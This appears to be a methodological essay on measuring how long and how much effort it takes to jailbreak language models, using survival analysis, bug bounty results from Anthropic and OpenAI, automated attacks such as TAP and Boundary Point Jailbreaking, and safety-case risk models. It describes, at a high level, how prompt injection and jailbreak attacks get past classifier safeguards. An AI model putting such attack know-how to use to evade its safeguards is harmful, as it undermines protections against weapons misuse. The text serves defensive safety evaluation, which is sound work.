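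In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) calculated Kaplan–Meier curves for a program that sent each of 60 harmful requests to three small models up to ten times, without changing the wording. But the medians published with the curves seem to leave out the requests that never succeeded. Llama 3.2 and Phi-3 Mini both have a listed median of two tries, although 90% of the requests never broke Llama and 48% never broke Phi. According to the curves, Phi's median is between six and ten tries and Llama's is more than ten.

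The same problem affects *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a contest in which teams wrote emails containing hidden instructions for an AI assistant. Teams that eventually succeeded had made an average of 89 submissions beforehand when a text classifier screened the emails, and 506 when a language model did. On one level of the contest, 60% of the teams that tried beat the classifier and 32% beat the language model. The language model average therefore probably leaves out more failed teams, so the averages probably understate the gap between the defences. The averages are also unstable, with standard deviations of 426 and 948 submissions, because a few teams took far longer than the rest.

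### Choosing a clock

Time to a first jailbreak can mean calendar time, minutes of active work, attempts or turns of conversation. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports two such times for a ten-day contest in which participants tried to make chatbots reveal protected data or misjudge requests. The median time to a first success was 13.6 hours after the contest began, but only 19 minutes after a team first opened a challenge. Most of the difference reflects when people started playing. Both medians cover only the 217 participants who solved something, out of 504 who registered.

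An attempt is not a standard unit either, because its length varies between studies. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven paid experts spent 144 hours attacking AI agents with prompt injections and made 2,894 submissions, about one every three minutes. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), twenty people attacked a model in 45-minute sessions and made 82 attempts, about one every eleven minutes. Each of these attempts was a conversation, with an average of 6.7 turns and a maximum of 26. If researchers count turns instead, the count usually restarts with each new conversation, so a jailbreak on the fourth turn may follow several conversations that the attacker gave up on.

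The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between a person and a program. Suppose a person who makes 20 attempts an hour succeeds on the eighth, after 24 minutes. A program that makes 3,000 attempts an hour succeeds on the 300th, after six minutes. The person needed far fewer attempts, but the program was four times as fast. If a programmer spent two days writing the program, the person's attack also took less human labour, at least for the first target. After a hundred targets, the program would probably have saved labour.

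Testers should choose the measure that matches what limits the attacker. If a provider bans accounts for suspicious messages, the number of attempts matters more than the time spent. Calendar time matters when the developer might notice an attack in progress and fix the weakness, and active minutes matter when the attacker is paying for skilled work.

### Why the hazard falls

Attacks often succeed early or not at all. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran an automated attack called TAP, which revises its prompts step by step. Of its 477 successes against Fable 5, 247 came at the first step, and new successes had dropped sharply by the third. The study concludes that extra steps bring diminishing returns.

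With human attackers, a falling hazard might mean that people run out of ideas, or that the skilled ones have already succeeded and left. In the second case, the less skilled make up a growing share of those still trying, so the hazard falls even if no individual's chance of success changes. The mixed test in the last section showed the same kind of sorting with easy and hard goals, and that sorting may also explain much of the early success against Fable 5.

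These explanations have different practical consequences. If people run out of ideas, a safeguard that has lasted an hour is fairly safe from the people still attacking it, until one of them learns a new trick. If the skilled attackers have already succeeded, the next skilled person to arrive will probably break it quickly. A single curve of first successes cannot show which explanation is right. Testers would need to watch the same people attack several similar targets, to see whether some are consistently faster and whether each person's chances fall during an attack.

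In Topol's simpler test of repeated requests, the hazard fell for Phi-3 Mini and stayed roughly constant for the other two models. Topol suggests that the early peak may be a period when Phi's safeguards weaken, and proposes resetting the conversation as a defence. However, the procedure seems to imply that each try began a new conversation, in which case earlier tries could not have weakened the safeguards. The hazard more likely fell because some requests were easier than others.

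Sorting can also hide learning. In a large contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. This does not show that each contestant had a constant hazard, because the count includes repeat successes, contestants could move freely between models, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. Some contestants may have been improving while others with better chances moved on.

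### When quitting is not independent of success

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that attackers who quit would have done as well as those who carried on. In the example above, three people quit before the hour was up. If none of them could have succeeded by then, 60% of attackers would still be unsuccessful at 60 minutes. If all three were about to succeed when they quit, that share would be 30%, and the median would drop to about half an hour. Publishing these two limits alongside the estimate would show readers how much the estimate depends on the assumption.

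People who are making no progress are probably more likely to quit. Bozdemir and colleagues' contest provides some evidence, although it concerns teams that never started a task rather than people who quit partway. All 124 teams with at least ten solved challenges tried the final one, and 73 solved it. Of the 93 teams with fewer solves, 47 never tried it, and only one of the 46 that tried succeeded. Across all the teams that tried, 44% succeeded. Assuming that the 47 teams that never tried would have succeeded at the same rate adds about 20 successes, but the results of the similar teams that tried suggest one at most.

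The error can also go the other way, if capable attackers get bored or leave for a more valuable target. Rewards also affect when attackers stop. Nasr and colleagues offered $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, and a contestant could take the prize from someone else by finding a shorter one. This gave people a reason to continue after they had succeeded, so their stopping times would be a poor guide to when ordinary users give up.

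Testers can also introduce the same bias. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) considers tests in which a program uses incoming results to decide how long to continue each run within a limited computing budget. Each run it stops early becomes a censored observation. If the program tends to stop runs that seem unlikely to succeed, the remaining runs will overstate the chance of success unless the analysis corrects for how the program chose which runs to stop.

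The simplest remedy is to give everyone the same amount of time and pay them to stay. In *Dark and Bright Side*, 19 of the 20 participants completed their 45 minutes, even though they rated effort the highest of the six kinds of workload they were asked about. When observation ends because the data ends, researchers can also keep only the cases they followed for long enough. *What Victims Take Away* (2026), which studies how players of a prompt-injection game reuse attacks they have received, kept only events followed by a full week of data, which removed about 2% of them. This filtering would work badly if people had left because they were failing, since it would remove mostly unsuccessful attackers.

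The choice of figure also depends on what the tester wants to know. In the example, 40% of the attackers broke the safeguard within an hour, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate is that 49% would have done so if nobody had quit. The 40% figure is better for describing what people do, because quitting is part of their behaviour. The 49% figure is more relevant to someone worried about attackers with the same skills and more patience.

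### Modelling time to jailbreak in practice

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) make the fullest use of these methods on jailbreaks in *Helpful to a Fault*. They tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, on 44 harmful tasks, each worded four ways, for a total of 176 prompts. The attacker was also a set of language models. One planned the strategies, another held the conversation, and two more checked for refusals and for progress. The attacker tried up to ten strategies per prompt, each lasting up to ten turns, and stopped at the first success. The study measured time in strategies, so a strategy that took three turns counted the same as one that took ten.

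On the prompts that did not name the tools to use, the attack succeeded 83% of the time against Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and 26% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, both 2025 models. Talokar and colleagues summarise how soon the successes came with a measure they call restricted mean jailbreak discovery (RMJD). It adds up the share of prompts that have succeeded by each strategy:

RMJD = [1 − S(1)] + [1 − S(2)] + … + [1 − S(10)]

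The RMJD is 5 if half the prompts succeed on the first strategy and the rest never do, but 0.5 if the same half succeed only on the tenth. The final ASR is 50% in both cases. The RMJD is also 5 if every prompt succeeds on the sixth strategy, so it should be reported with the full curve. The five models ranked in the same order however many strategies the researchers allowed.

In this test, the Kaplan–Meier method made no difference to the curve. Every attack continued until it succeeded or had used ten strategies, so none stopped early, and 1 − S(s) is the ASR at s strategies. The confidence intervals treat the prompts as independent, so they are probably too narrow if the four wordings of a task tend to succeed or fail together.

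Talokar and colleagues also asked whether attacks in some languages succeed sooner than in English. They used the Cox model, which assumes that a factor such as language multiplies the hazard by the same amount at every step:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

The variable x is 1 for an attack in, say, Urdu and 0 for one in English. The baseline hazard h₀(t) can have any shape, and exp(β) is the hazard ratio. A ratio of 1.5 means that, among attacks that have not yet succeeded, one in Urdu is 1.5 times as likely to succeed at each step as one in English. To estimate β, researchers compare each attack that succeeds with all those still running at that point. Talokar and colleagues gave every harmful task its own baseline, so that a language would not seem less effective just because its attacks involved harder tasks.

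They calculated 18 hazard ratios, for six languages on three models. Five had 95% confidence intervals that excluded 1, while chance alone would produce about one such interval. For attacks in Urdu on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the interval was 1.18 to 2.08. For attacks in Telugu on Qwen3-Next, it was 0.44 to 0.74, but the low ratio is weak evidence of stronger safeguards because it arose mainly from the model misusing its tools in that language.

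The assumption of a constant ratio often needs checking. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, checked it in a study where the event was a wrong answer, not a jailbreak. Nine models first answered a question correctly, and then scripted follow-up messages challenged the answer for up to eight turns. The assumption failed for some of the most important factors, whose effects changed during the conversation. Li and colleagues also fitted accelerated failure time models, in which a factor stretches or shrinks the time to failure:

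log T = μ + σε

The factors determine μ, ε is random variation, and σ sets the size of that variation. These models had about half the prediction error of the Cox models. They may also be easier to explain, since a developer can say that a new safeguard doubles the time an attacker needs.

Both studies used automated attackers, as did Topol. There appears to be no published survival analysis of people jailbreaking language models. The closest is in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), where people tried to break into a computer network with and without a language model's help. Among novices who reached the same stage both times, the help saved an average of 9 minutes and 12 seconds per stage. But when the researchers compared full survival curves, which include people who did not finish a stage, they found no statistically significant difference. Researchers could do a survival analysis of human jailbreakers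 with records like those from the Gandalf game, but they would also have to account for why people quit.

### Whether the first success matters

Critics can object that the first success may be trivial. Topol counted a reply as a jailbreak if the model refused the overall goal but supplied usable steps towards it, and such a reply might end the timing long before the attacker has anything dangerous. Talokar and colleagues give a clearer example in *Helpful to a Fault*, which scored how much of each harmful task the agent had carried out as well as recording success. When the prompts named the tools to use, the success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 fell from 50% to 39%, but the harm score rose from 31 to 37 out of 100. One reason is that a model can satisfy the judges by answering from its own knowledge without carrying out the task. The time to the first success alone would not have shown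 the extra harm.

For some prompt injections, though, the attacker needs only one success. In the main phase of *LLMail-Inject*, fewer than 1% of about 371,000 submissions got past the defence and made the assistant send the right message to the right address. In a real attack, a single one of these could have sent a victim's private data to the attacker, and later failures would not have undone the leak. People can also reach their goal often even when few of their queries succeed. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that 2% of queries succeeded on the red-teaming platform Crucible, but users solved 49% of the challenges they attempted.

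The objection is stronger for jailbreaks that must produce detailed and correct instructions. Testers can partly answer it by measuring the time until the first reply that an expert judges useful. Even then, an attacker with a long project may need hundreds of useful replies, and a prompt that worked for the first question may fail on the next.

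## The case for the effort a universal jailbreak takes

Making a biological or chemical weapon could take weeks or months, and someone using a model to help would need a jailbreak that keeps working throughout. On this view, the best measure of a safeguard is how much work it takes to find such a jailbreak.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a model could greatly help someone without scientific training only if it answered the vast majority of the questions their project raised. The answers would have to be detailed and specific, and also reliable, since a novice cannot check them. A universal jailbreak would provide all of this because it effectively turns the model into one without safeguards.

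To show why partial success might not be enough, Sharma and colleagues imagine a scientific process with N steps. Based on the results of their most successful tester, they give the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. The chance of a detailed answer at every step is 0.6^N, which is about 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult. An attacker who could find the missing answers in a textbook would do better.

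The value of a universal jailbreak also depends on how many answers the attacker needs. Suppose it takes H hours to find one and u hours to apply it to each question, while jailbreaking a single question separately takes s hours. Looking for the universal method saves time if the number of questions, n, is large enough:

n > H / (s − u)

If H is 30 hours, u is three minutes and s is one hour, the universal method is quicker for 32 questions or more. Someone who wants a single answer has no reason to look for a universal jailbreak. This measure therefore suits attackers with long projects and is a poor guide to what casual users do.

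### What counts as universal

Testers disagree about what counts as a universal jailbreak. In Anthropic's first test, it had to get answers to all ten questions on a fixed list, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, requires success on more than 75% of requests in a domain. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a way of rewriting questions that is automatic or trivially easy for a person and makes the model respond as it would if the user had unrestricted access.

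A jailbreak can count as universal under one of these definitions but not another. One that works on eight of ten questions would meet FAR.AI's threshold but fail Anthropic's test. One that gets half the detail on all ten would pass Anthropic's test but not meet the definition in *An Example Safety Case*. That definition also excludes a method that always succeeds in the end but needs an expert to rework it for every question.

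Another problem with testing on a fixed list of questions is that the list is short. Anthropic has used ten questions and later eight, and OpenAI has used ten and later five. The table shows what such short lists would imply if the questions were a random sample from the domain.

| Questions on the list | Chance of passing if the method works on 75% of the domain | Chance of passing if it works on 90% | Share of the domain at which a method would pass 5% of the time |
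|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 35% | 74% |
| 8 | 10% | 43% | 69% |
| 5 | 24% | 59% | 55% |

A jailbreak that works on nine questions in ten would usually pass a five-question test but fail a ten-question one. But attackers who know the questions can adjust their method until it works on all of them. This makes passing easier than the table suggests, and weaker evidence that the method would work on other questions.

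### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

The best-known figures for expert hours come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects.

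The institute measured the time and effort an expert red-teamer took to find an attack that got the model to comply with a high proportion of harmful requests. It warns that compliance may not reflect the real risk, since an answer can be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. It also expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

The 40-fold rise is based on one time for each system, so we can't tell how much it would change with a different expert. It also compares two different tasks. The first expert took ten minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public, while the second had to develop a new method. If the second system's jailbreak became public, its time might fall to minutes too.

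Differences within a single model can be almost as large. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the speaker describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. UK AISI also found that the effort varied by subject, and even within one subject some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. The effort varies widely between providers too. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. Models with public parameters were quick to break, since an attacker can easily remove their refusals and switch off any separate filters.

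UK AISI attributes these gaps mainly to how much work each company puts into its defences. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. When the institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public contest, the test scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. An average number of expert hours for "current models" would therefore mean very little without a breakdown by provider and subject.

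The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, but it often has help that outsiders lack, so an equally skilled outside attacker would probably need longer. OpenAI, for example, gave the institute's testers prototypes of the safeguards, versions of models with some protections removed, and internal policy guidance. It also let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, and turned off certain protections so that they could study the others separately.

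Results from 2026 suggest that experts can still break the newest systems fairly quickly, at least in cybersecurity. According to the security vendor Penligent, the GPT-5.6 system card (OpenAI's July 2026 report on the model's safety testing) states that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing before the launch. Some took only hours to develop. They worked throughout long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and did not appear to make the model worse at those tasks. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

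Human hours also no longer measure all the effort of finding a universal jailbreak. In February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search for universal jailbreaks automatically, or about 80 years on a single chip. An attacker with such a tool might need little skilled labour but a great deal of computing, so counting only expert hours would leave out most of the expense.

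### Anthropic's bounty and public demo

Anthropic has published the most detailed results from large groups of people. It tested Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen a user's messages and the model's replies. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

The first test was a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. Over two months, these participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A full success paid up to $15,000.

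Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Of the 113 reports that participants submitted, Sharma and colleagues excluded 28, mostly because they did not apply to the test. In nine reports, the model answered more than six questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. It answered no more than five questions in full detail in any one report, and six across all the reports from the most successful participant. One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but the jailbreak had worked because of an error in how Anthropic had installed the filters.

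Even these figures may overstate what participants achieved. A program scored each answer by looking for key information, and Sharma and colleagues found that many high-scoring answers would have been much less useful than an unguarded model's. When they tried a tenth of the participants' prompts on a model with no safety training, it gave a sufficiently detailed answer only about 16% of the time, probably because people had changed the questions so heavily to get past the filters. But the prototype was also too strict for real use, since it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site.

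The second test was open to the public and ran for a week in February 2025. Anthropic's announcement of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 participants together had more than 300,000 chat interactions and spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak. Another was a borderline case, because the method needed substantial changes for some questions and the participant had to supply parts of the last answer. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

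Of the participants, 1.2% passed every level and 0.3% had a universal jailbreak. A chart in the announcement shows 339 people passing the first level, so the participant count seems to leave out anyone who failed it. The true shares may therefore be lower.

Anthropic points out two ways in which the demo was easier than a real attack. Participants could check each answer with an automatic grader, but a criminal might have to try out the instructions to learn whether they were right. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could normally watch for suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

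Blocking jailbreaks could multiply the effort a long project requires. If a jailbreak takes seven hours to find and the provider blocks it after two weeks, an attacker who needs ten weeks of access would need five jailbreaks, or 35 hours of work if each is as hard to find as the first. An attacker who uses a jailbreak sparingly and tells nobody might keep it much longer.

Anthropic also tested an updated version of the classifiers automatically, with 10,000 generated prompts. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The 4.4% rate is a poor guide to the demo's results. If each chat interaction had a 4.4% chance of passing a level, passing all eight would take about 180 interactions on average. Participants averaged almost 900 each, yet only four passed all eight levels. One reason is that the automated test used a looser standard, counting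 an answer as a success if it covered as little as a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answer. Participants' messages also included a lot of exploration that was unlikely to succeed.

The 4.4% could also mislead in the opposite direction. Sharma and colleagues found that no technique in the automated test got the model to answer all ten questions. A developer with only those results might have concluded that the classifiers were safe from universal jailbreaks, but a participant in the demo found one within a week.

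### How testers estimate hours

Nobody watched the participants work, so the hours are estimates from usage records. Sharma and colleagues divided time into equal blocks and counted a person as active in any block in which they sent at least one query. If d is the length of a block and Bᵢ is the number of active blocks for person i, the total is

T = d × (B₁ + B₂ + … )

The result depends on the block length, d. Suppose someone sends messages at 10:01, 10:03, 10:14 and 10:31. With five-minute blocks, they are active in three blocks, which counts as 15 minutes of work. With 15-minute blocks, they are active in two, which counts as 30 minutes.

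Sharma and colleagues asked participants how long they had worked and set d to the length that best matched the 69 replies. This gave a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in most accounts of the bounty is therefore a cautious figure, corresponding to the low end of that interval. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have reported too many hours, although they paid $50 for each reply regardless of the hours reported. Excluding queries sent too fast for a person to have typed them changed the total by less than 150 hours.

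Fitting the blocks to people's own reports should capture some of the time they spent reading and thinking between messages. A later Anthropic study used five-minute blocks throughout, so its totals are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

A group's total time also differs from the time one expert needs. The demo's 3,700 hours come to about 11 per participant, which may be too little for most people to develop a new method.

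### The next generation of classifiers

That later study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reports bounties on four versions of the classifiers. The "last-generation" version checks messages and replies separately, while the exchange classifier checks each reply together with the message that prompted it. The two-stage version uses a filter that takes little compute to pick out suspicious exchanges, which a better one then examines. In the production version, the first stage instead monitors the internal activity of the model it protects.

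Participants again had eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack "high-risk" if it gets the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In the table, only attacks that got answers to all eight count as universal.

| Version | Queries | High-risk attacks | High-risk attacks per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks | Time to find |
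|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 | 27 hours on average (universal) |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 | 100 hours (universal) |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 | 33 hours on average (high-risk) |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 30 hours (high-risk) |

The production version appears to be the hardest to break, but the evidence is thin because participants tested it least, for an estimated 1,736 hours. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and none about 32% of the time. The single high-risk attack is slightly better evidence, because the previous generation's rate would produce 3.7 such attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

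Finding no universal jailbreak in a test only puts an upper limit on the rate at which people find them. If that rate is a constant r per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls below 5% only when r is greater than about 3/T. With no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one every 580 hours. The earlier prototype's 4,720 hours rule out a rate above about one every 1,570 hours. Neither result means that a particular expert would need that long, since the formula assumes that everyone's hours are equally productive.

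Like the averages in the last section, the discovery times leave out everyone who failed. Cunningham and colleagues note that the production version had the longest minimum discovery time, at 30 hours. But a minimum tends to fall as more people find attacks, and only one person found an attack on that version. The times for individual attacks are also the finders' own estimates, not calculations from the usage records.

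Accounts of these results differ, partly because they refer to different tests. Against the first generation of classifiers, red-teamers found no universal jailbreaks in the original bounty, one in the public demo and four in the later bounty. In its summary of the new research, Anthropic reports one and calls the test a bug bounty. Anthropic also says that no red-teamer had yet found a universal jailbreak for the new system, which matches the paper's results for the production version. However, *Constitutional Classifiers++* adds in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using substantial effort and automated tools.

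The two-stage version passed a fairly demanding test. At the previous generation's rate, participants would have found about three universal jailbreaks in 569,000 queries, with only about a 4% chance of finding none. The bounty was good evidence that its participants would find the new version harder to jailbreak. It was poor evidence of how much difficulty better-equipped experts would have.

The deployed classifiers were soon broken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Boundary Point Jailbreaking against them on three Claude models. Between 92% and 100% of the resulting queries got past the classifiers, although the test used only 25 harmful requests.

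Anthropic has since run a bounty on Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model. SC Media reports that participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks, but no universal ones. This is also a small test. If universal jailbreaks turned up once every 3,700 hours, as in the public demo, participants would find none in 1,000 hours about three quarters of the time. In Anthropic's own automated tests on simple hacking tasks, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8. The company had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic tasks.

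### OpenAI's bounties and the price of a jailbreak

OpenAI has run similar bounties for biology, but with few public results. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) challenged participants to find a single prompt that would get ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks, to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. It offered $25,000 for the first such prompt and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the ten questions, and its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) lists the same rewards and adds that the prompt must not trigger moderation.

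In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and kept the top reward at $25,000. Participants had to sign an agreement that bars them from publishing any prompts, replies or findings. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme in July and doubled the reward to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6. The announcement gives no results, hours or number of participants.

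Rising rewards don't necessarily mean that jailbreaks take more effort, because a company sets its reward in advance and the amount may reflect its budget or how badly it wants people to take part. For example, OpenAI doubled the reward for jailbreaking GPT-5.5 about eleven weeks after applications opened, even though the model was the same.

A claimed reward shows only that the finder would accept that much. They might have accepted less, and the work may have cost them far less. An unclaimed reward is even harder to interpret. The jailbreak may cost more to find than the reward pays, or people may have thought their chance of winning was too low to justify the work. Others may not have wanted to sign the agreement, or may have preferred to keep their method to themselves.

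Payments per hour don't help much either. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in its first bounty, including almost $3,000 for the surveys. The rest is about $20 per estimated hour, or between $12 and $28 across the confidence interval. The public demo paid $55,000 for 3,700 hours, or about $15 an hour, and all of the money went to the four successful entrants. Anthropic announced the prizes two days after the demo opened, so some people had started work without expecting any money. These rates are probably well below what a criminal would have to pay a specialist, since many participants worked for interest or reputation.

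Rewards also influence what people look for. In the first bounty, an answer got full credit if it had at least half the detail of an answer from an unguarded model, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found more powerful attacks with better incentives. Cunningham and colleagues later raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid less for attacks that got answers to only some questions, and added 5% for each especially detailed answer.

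A price negotiated between buyers and sellers would be more informative. *An Example Safety Case* suggests that developers watch black markets and buy any jailbreak that becomes cheap enough for a novice attacker, whom it defines as having less than $30,000. OpenAI's current reward is above that figure, but a novice might still be able to afford a jailbreak, because a seller could offer the same method to many buyers.

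### Partial jailbreaks

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, objects that partial jailbreaks matter too. A test that measures only the expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak would record "none found" both for a model that never answers a harmful question and for one that answers nine out of ten.

Anthropic's first bounty shows how much such a result can leave out. Each of the ten questions was answered to the half-detail standard in at least four reports, and the easiest in more than 30. No single report covered all ten, but someone who had read all the reports would have had a method for each question. Criminals could assemble a similar set by sharing their methods. However, the most successful participant got full detail on only six questions, and many of the half-detail answers were not very useful.

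The strength of the objection depends on what the attacker needs. Making a weapon involves many steps, and a missing answer may stop the whole project. In cybersecurity, however, a jailbreak that reveals a single unknown weakness in widely used software could be very damaging even if it never works again.

Anthropic partly accepts this in a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks that it published in 2026. Universality is only one of four things the scale scores. The others are how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it. The total gives a rating from 0 to 4. Anthropic cannot lower this rating, but can raise it if a single output is dangerous enough or if several jailbreaks are worse in combination.

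The value of a partial jailbreak can also change with time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have been dangerous. A model that finds it today would score zero, because every security scanner already detects it. If the jailbreak took the same work in both cases, its measure in expert hours would not change.

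Testers can measure time and still count partial success. Clymer and colleagues plot how many harmful requests each red-teamer has fulfilled after a given time. If an attacker got eight of ten answers in the first hour and the last two after another 40, a plain measure of expert hours would be 41. The curve would also show that most of the protection was gone after the first hour.

### Whether jailbroken answers lose quality

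Defenders might hope that a universal jailbreak gives worse answers than an unguarded model. Complicated jailbreaks often disguise a question or surround it with other instructions, which can distract the model. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality the jailbreak tax, a term from a 2025 paper by Kristina Nikolić and colleagues. If the tax were high, even a jailbreak found in only a few hours might be of little use.

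Some jailbreaks make a model much less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two on Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, using difficult but harmless science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one jailbreak and to 32% with the other.

Zhu and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Many of the jailbreaks came from bounty participants and government red-teamers. For each one, they calculated

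relative loss = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without it

Accuracy fell by an average of 33.1% (20.4 percentage points) for Haiku 4.5, the least capable model tested, and 7.7% (7.1 points) for Opus 4.6 when it could reason for as long as possible. Much of the difference arises because weaker models often cannot decode a disguised question, so they fail before they start on the science. The loss therefore seems to shrink as models improve, whereas defenders would want it to grow.

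The loss of accuracy also varied with the task and the attack. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly tested knowledge. Several complicated jailbreaks that often got past the classifiers cut the model's accuracy by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking avoided this trade-off, with a loss of only 2% on Opus 4.6, and its most evasive prompts did no more damage to the answers than its other prompts.

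These results probably understate how much performance a real attacker would lose. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and used the correct answers to find the most accurate one for each jailbreak and question set, then reported that result. A novice without those answers would not know which way was best. Choosing from a list of answers is also easier than guiding a long project. In a preliminary test on a task that took the model many steps, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average, even with a version of Opus 4.6 trained to answer everything.

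Zhu and colleagues still recommend that developers not rely on the jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, when arguing that a model is safe. Anyone measuring expert hours therefore needs to decide carefully when to stop timing. UK AISI's comparisons between providers, subjects and types of access count the time until an expert has a jailbreak whose answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Anthropic's bounties accept answers with half the detail, so an attack could meet Anthropic's standard hours before it met UK AISI's.

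## Turning hours of effort into an estimate of risk

Suppose an expert needs 30 hours to find a universal jailbreak. Whether that would stop an attacker depends on how long the rest of the project takes and how soon the attacker would give up. Clymer and colleagues propose a way to combine these factors in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example concerns a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and it converts testers' hours into expected harm per year.

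### From testers' hours to a curve

The developer first needs a set of harmful requests like those a real attacker would make. Specialists in the threat write these requests, covering each stage of the attacker's project in realistic proportions. They don't show the list to the team that builds the safeguards, because that team might then defend only against those requests.

Testers then try to get the requests answered, in any order and with any wording. A grader compares each answer with one from the unguarded model and scores it from 0 (no help) to 1 (equally helpful). Each tester's results form a "safeguard evasion cost" curve, the plot of requests fulfilled against time mentioned in the last section.

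Testers who keep losing their accounts to bans spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, they therefore keep their accounts but learn when they would have been banned, and each of these bans adds time to their score. To work out how much time to add, a separate team tries to get new accounts past the provider's identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers cannot use. If a tester fulfils 40 requests in 12 hours and would have lost three accounts that each take five hours to replace, the curve shows 40 requests at 27 hours.

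Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the point the testers reached. This gives a probability distribution for E(r), the total time an attacker needs to evade the safeguards for r requests.

### The uplift model

The uplift model estimates how much harm the guarded assistant adds to what would happen anyway. Its other inputs come from experts' judgement and from tests of the unguarded model:

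- a is the expected number of attempts per year.
- D is the expected damage from a successful attempt.
- T is the time an attacker will spend before giving up, with probability density f(t).
- p_none(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it without an assistant.
- p_pre(t) is the same chance with an unguarded assistant.
- Q is the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per day to an unguarded assistant.

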